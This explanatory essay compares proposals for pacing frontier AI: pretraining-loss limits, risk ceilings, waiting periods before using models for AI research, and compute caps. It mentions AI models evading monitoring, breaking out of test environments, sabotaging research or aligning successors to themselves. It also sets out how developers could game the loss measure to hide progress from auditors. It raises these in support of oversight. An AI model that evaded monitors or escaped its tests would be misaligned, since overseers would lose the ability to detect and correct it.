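Pachocki wants AI companies to compare their models by pretraining loss and base shared safety standards on it. In the passage Davidmanheim quotes, he proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which look for signs of trouble in the reasoning a model writes out.

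This sets a condition for ending the pause as well as for starting it. OpenAI staff said at the time that the idea was not yet a specific proposal. The obvious place for a first limit would be just above the 0.70 to 0.68 window, in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities.

A loss limit has an advantage over a capability test because developers can forecast loss before a large run. They could see that a planned model would cross the limit and decide not to train it, so the rule doesn't depend on a model landing in a warning band. The limit is also tied to a level of loss rather than a date, so if pretraining speeds up, companies reach it sooner and the rule still works, even if nobody has noticed the speedup.

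A limit on loss also covers better pretraining algorithms, which a limit on compute would not. A METR researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes considers loss a better basis than compute alone for this reason. Anthropic's figures support this view. Faisal reports that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute, so a rule that began at that threshold would have missed them.

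Loss per token depends on the size of the tokens, so comparing companies by it can mislead. Suppose one company splits a passage into 250 tokens with an average loss of 0.70, and another splits it into 350 tokens with an average loss of 0.50. The total loss is 175 in both cases, so the models predict the passage equally well, but a limit of 0.68 per token would stop only the second. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens solves this. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared set of test documents.

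#### Kaplan's three objections

Kaplan welcomes the idea of shared measures but sees three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), an article from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes them.

His first objection is that loss doesn't measure the gains from reinforcement learning. A limit between the losses of o3 and GPT-4.5 would have allowed o3 but stopped GPT-4.5, the weaker model.

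Second, developers could easily game the measure by changing their training to raise the loss without weakening the model. In an extreme example from Larsen and colleagues, a model that gives the letter Z a probability of zero could still be very capable, but its loss on ordinary text would be infinite.

A developer could hide progress more subtly by multiplying all of its model's probabilities by 0.9 and spreading the remaining 10 per cent evenly over the whole vocabulary. The possible next tokens would stay in the same order, so a model that always picks the most likely one would write exactly as before. But its measured loss would rise by almost −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. A model with a true loss of 0.65 would appear to have a loss of about 0.75, well outside Pachocki's window. At the rate of progress since February 2026, that would hide about eight months of work.

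An auditor with access to the model could easily spot and reverse this trick. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and give suspicious models some extra training to bring out hidden ability. They are less sure what should count as gaming. For example, a company might have good reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once, which could also worsen its loss on the standard test. Davidmanheim thinks loss is still harder to game than most other plausible measures.

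Kaplan's third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce misaligned models. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments (simulated tasks in which models practise) and evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Lorica reports that Anthropic is also concerned that companies could use the time to find better ways to train.

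#### Whether an incomplete limit helps

Larsen and colleagues had answered the objection about reinforcement learning two days before Kaplan's article appeared. They accept that a limit on loss is incomplete, but think it would still slow dangerous progress and give companies a first standard to improve on. If it worked, companies could add limits on post-training later. They think this is more likely than a weak standard crowding out a better one.

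We can test this reply with the scale-up model. Suppose that half of the danger comes from pretraining and half from reinforcement learning, so each contributes 5 to the expected loss of 10 from continuing blindly. Pausing only pretraining halves its part to 2.5. The pause itself adds 1.5 to the expected loss, instead of the 3 that a full pause adds, because other work continues. The total is then 1.5 + 2.5 + 5 = 9, which is better than continuing blindly but worse than a full pause, much as Larsen and colleagues suggest.

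But their reply doesn't fully answer Kaplan's third objection, because a limit that moves effort into reinforcement learning could make reinforcement learning more dangerous. In this example, the limit does more harm than good if it increases that danger by more than a fifth. Nobody has measured this effect. A company that already does as much reinforcement learning as is useful would have little room to do more, while one with a lot of idle compute could do much more.

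Besides loss, Kaplan would track a model's overall capability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Faisal reports that he also wants auditors inside the companies to check the figures for models that outsiders can't use. Lorica has a similar list, and plans to watch what share of model-building work AI does and whether people are getting better at monitoring it.

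An overall capability score would have shown the improvement in Anthropic's three Sonnet models that loss did not show, but a developer can measure this score only once the model exists. The two measures therefore work best together. Developers can use a loss limit to block a risky pretraining run and a capability score to detect what reinforcement learning adds. Kaplan's second measure is valuable because a model that can evade monitoring makes every later alarm less reliable.

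### A ceiling on risk

Loss and capability are both proxies for risk, which is what people want to limit. Lifland and colleagues consider a maximum level of risk the best in principle of the options they describe. Outside assessors would estimate the risk from each company, and the government would act on the results. Their example is a limit of 1 per cent existential risk per company per month.

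This limit still allows a great deal of danger. A company that stayed exactly at the limit for a year would have an 11 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one company did so would be 30 per cent with three such companies and 45 per cent with five. To keep the combined risk from three companies to 1 per cent a year, each would need a monthly limit of about 0.028 per cent.

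Under a risk ceiling, a company could move quickly when it had good evidence of safety. Companies would also have a reason to agree on a safer algorithm, even one a tenth as efficient, because it would lower the assessed risk for all of them. A rule that counts only compute or loss doesn't reward safety in this way.

The ceiling is also the only one of these rules that makes unpredictability itself a reason to slow down. Suppose each unit of capability adds 0.25 per cent to the risk, so a company can gain just under four units a month. If assessors foresee a jump of 13 units, they estimate its risk at 3.25 per cent and block it until better safeguards cut that by more than two thirds. If they put the chance of such a jump at one in ten, and otherwise expect a gain of one unit, the average gain is 2.2 units and the risk is 0.55 per cent, so the company may continue. If they put the chance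 at one in four, the average gain is four units and the risk is 1 per cent, so the company has to stop.

The assessors therefore need a sensible estimate of how likely a jump is, but they don't need to know whether one will come. If they don't consider that a jump is possible, they will estimate the risk at 0.25 per cent and the ceiling will have no effect. A good safety record can't correct them quickly, because a company with a true risk of 1 per cent a month would, on average, operate for more than eight years before a catastrophe.

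The estimates are also likely to be disputed. Serious forecasters differ severalfold on the overall chance of an AI catastrophe, and estimating how much one company adds to that risk in one month is harder. Lifland and colleagues recognise that such subjective judgements leave the system exposed to an incompetent or malicious government, and they would introduce simpler rules first.

Who makes the assessment matters almost as much as the number. Karpf asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself, since the companies are competing for customers and investors. Amodei proposes placing outside evaluators inside each company with roughly an employee's access, as bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic has started doing this voluntarily. Lifland supports it and thinks the government should have the final power to block a model. He expects contested decisions and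 "many huge problems", but considers this better than trusting companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits.

### A speed limit on AI that improves AI

Amodei says that AI has been advancing drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because it is getting better at helping to build the next generation. His speed limit targets this cause. He describes a spectrum of recursive self-improvement, from AI that writes code for filtering data to AI that builds its successor without any human involvement or understanding. To keep companies away from the far end, he proposes that they wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. A government agency could extend the wait substantially.

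Lifland estimates that this would delay the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months if companies applied it to every improvement from January 2027. The 14-day wait Anthropic is trying would delay it by about four weeks. Lifland and colleagues suggest a much longer wait, in which companies could use only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. This would also postpone when AI systems could sabotage research or align the next model with themselves.

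A waiting period has the advantage of holding a company back more as its research speeds up, without anyone having to update the rule. Suppose a company takes eight months to develop its next model, and AI later cuts this to one month. A two-month wait would go from a quarter of the development time to twice that time.

A 60-day wait before a company uses a new model for AI research does less about a jump that comes from a new training method, because the company can still create the model and use it for other work. The wait does leave time for testing between the jump and the next round of research. METR needs one to two weeks to measure a model under normal conditions, so 60 days would be enough for several rounds of tests. This helps whether or not anyone foresaw the jump, provided that the danger comes from using the model for AI research. It wouldn't stop a model from breaking out of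 its test environment on the first day.

Someone also has to decide which models are "significantly" more capable. A company could release many small improvements that each fall below that standard but together add up to a large one. Applying the wait to every model closes this loophole, and Lifland assumed this in his estimates.

Limits on research compute slow the same process at an earlier point. Besides the AI Futures Project's cap on capability research, Lifland and colleagues describe a rule requiring companies to spend 70 per cent of their compute on outside customers and 25 per cent on safety research that they publish, which would leave 5 per cent for everything else. Publishing all the code and results would make it harder to disguise capability research as safety work, because rivals could copy it and auditors could spot the worst violations. Stein-Perlman ranks compute caps first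 and waiting periods second among all ways of pacing AI. He thinks limiting which models a company may create is a fundamentally bad approach, partly because research continues in the background.

Apart from an immediate pause, these rules need the least foresight, because auditors only have to check dates and budgets. They also do the least to stop a particular dangerous model. A company could obey them and still cross the danger threshold a few months later than it otherwise would have.

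Anthropic's voluntary pause in November was weaker still. Faisal reports that the company delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks over concerns about self-improvement. Lifland puts the effect of such a delay at two or three days, so a company loses little, and gains little safety, when it stops one activity and continues the rest.

### How rivals change the ranking

A company or country that pauses alone gives its rivals time to catch up, so its lead limits how long it can stop. At Gan's central estimate, safety research with its usual share of compute removes 23 per cent of later danger in three months, 40 per cent in six months and 64 per cent in a year. A leader three months ahead could therefore remove only about a third as much danger as a one-year pause would.

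A rival may also be less careful once it is ahead. Suppose there is a 40 per cent chance that a rival overtakes during a pause and undoes all the good that the pause would have done. Pause effectiveness then falls from 50 to 30 per cent. With the scale-up model's other starting numbers, the expected losses are:

| Policy | No close rival | Close rival |
|---|---|---|
| Continue blindly | 10 | 10 |
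| Pause now | 8 | 10 |
| Monitor, tests catch 80% | 6.5 | 8.1 |
| Monitor, tests catch 30% | 8.9 | 9.5 |

Pausing now is better than relying on the weak tests only when the developer has no rival. A developer with a rival does better to rely on even the weak tests, because it then gives up its lead only if a test raises an alarm.

These figures apply to a pause by one side. A joint pause removes most of the danger from rivals, so the figures in the first column apply again. The case for stopping immediately is therefore much stronger if stopping makes a joint pause likely. Lifland thinks stopping would show China that the US was serious. Amodei wants the US to seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls, but he doesn't want progress to halt in the meantime. He says some useful forms of coordination between US companies are legally difficult without government support.

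The 40 per cent figure could be too high for China. Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because they would have weaker American models to train on and less advanced research to steal. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. A short pause is therefore less risky than it would be in the simplest version of the race, but the many years Lifland thinks safety requires would still exceed the American lead.

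The scale-up model leaves out the possibility that people may stop listening after false alarms. Suppose that everyone obeys alarms until one proves false, then ignores all later ones. If each harmless scale-up has a 10 per cent chance of setting off a false alarm, there is a 41 per cent chance of at least one in the first five. If the sixth scale-up is dangerous, tests that catch 80 per cent of dangers will lead to a pause only 47 per cent of the time, just below the 48 per cent that monitoring needed. Halving the false-alarm rate would raise the chance of a pause to 62 per cent.

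Pausing immediately can also use up credibility. If the next scale-up has a 10 per cent chance of being dangerous, the pause will turn out to have been unnecessary nine times out of ten, and its opponents will point this out.

Some actors may be able to pause only once, because pausing would use up their lead or a brief period of political support. These actors gain the most from good forecasts. Suppose that five scale-ups lie ahead, at most one is dangerous, and each has a 10 per cent chance of being the dangerous one. A pause loses 3 units of value and halves the danger of the next scale-up only. Suppose also, for simplicity, that development continues even after a disaster.

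| Actor | Expected loss without a forecast | With a perfect forecast | Value of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can pause every time | 40 | 26.5 | 13.5 |
| Can pause once | 48 | 26.5 | 21.5 |

An actor that can pause every time uses the forecast only to avoid unnecessary pauses. One that can pause once also uses it to choose the right moment, which it would otherwise have to guess. Even an imperfect forecast that only narrowed the danger to two of the five scale-ups would reduce the actor's expected loss from 48 to 39.

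A government that can pause only once might wait for stronger evidence than a company that can stop for two weeks and start again. But if progress is sudden, that evidence may never come, or may come too late for the pause to help.

### The rules side by side

The table assumes that companies obey each rule and that no rival outside the rule is close behind. A close rival makes an immediate pause by one side less attractive and a rule that several companies can check more attractive.

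| Rule | What triggers it | What people have to know | Smooth progress | Accelerating progress | Sudden jump, foreseen | Sudden jump, unforeseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate pause | Nothing, it starts now | When it is safe to resume | Safe but often unnecessary | Safe, but may stop earlier than needed | Safe, but gives up the harmless steps before the jump | Best protection |
| Capability trigger | A test result | That tests will show the danger before a model reaches it | Best choice if tests are good | Weaker as steps outgrow the warning band | Works if developers pause before the jump | Probably too late |
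| Loss limit | Pretraining loss reaches an agreed level | Roughly which loss is dangerous | Covers pretraining only | Takes effect sooner without any change to the rule | Can block a pretraining run before it starts | Misses jumps from reinforcement learning |
| Risk ceiling | Estimated monthly risk passes a limit | How dangerous the next step is | Good if the estimates are sound | Slows companies as steps grow | Blocks the jump until safeguards improve | Helps only if assessors allow for a jump |
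| Speed limit | A company finishes a more capable model | When training ended and how staff use the model | Adds a modest delay | Strongest when AI drives the acceleration | Allows time for tests before the next round of research | Same, but does not prevent the jump |
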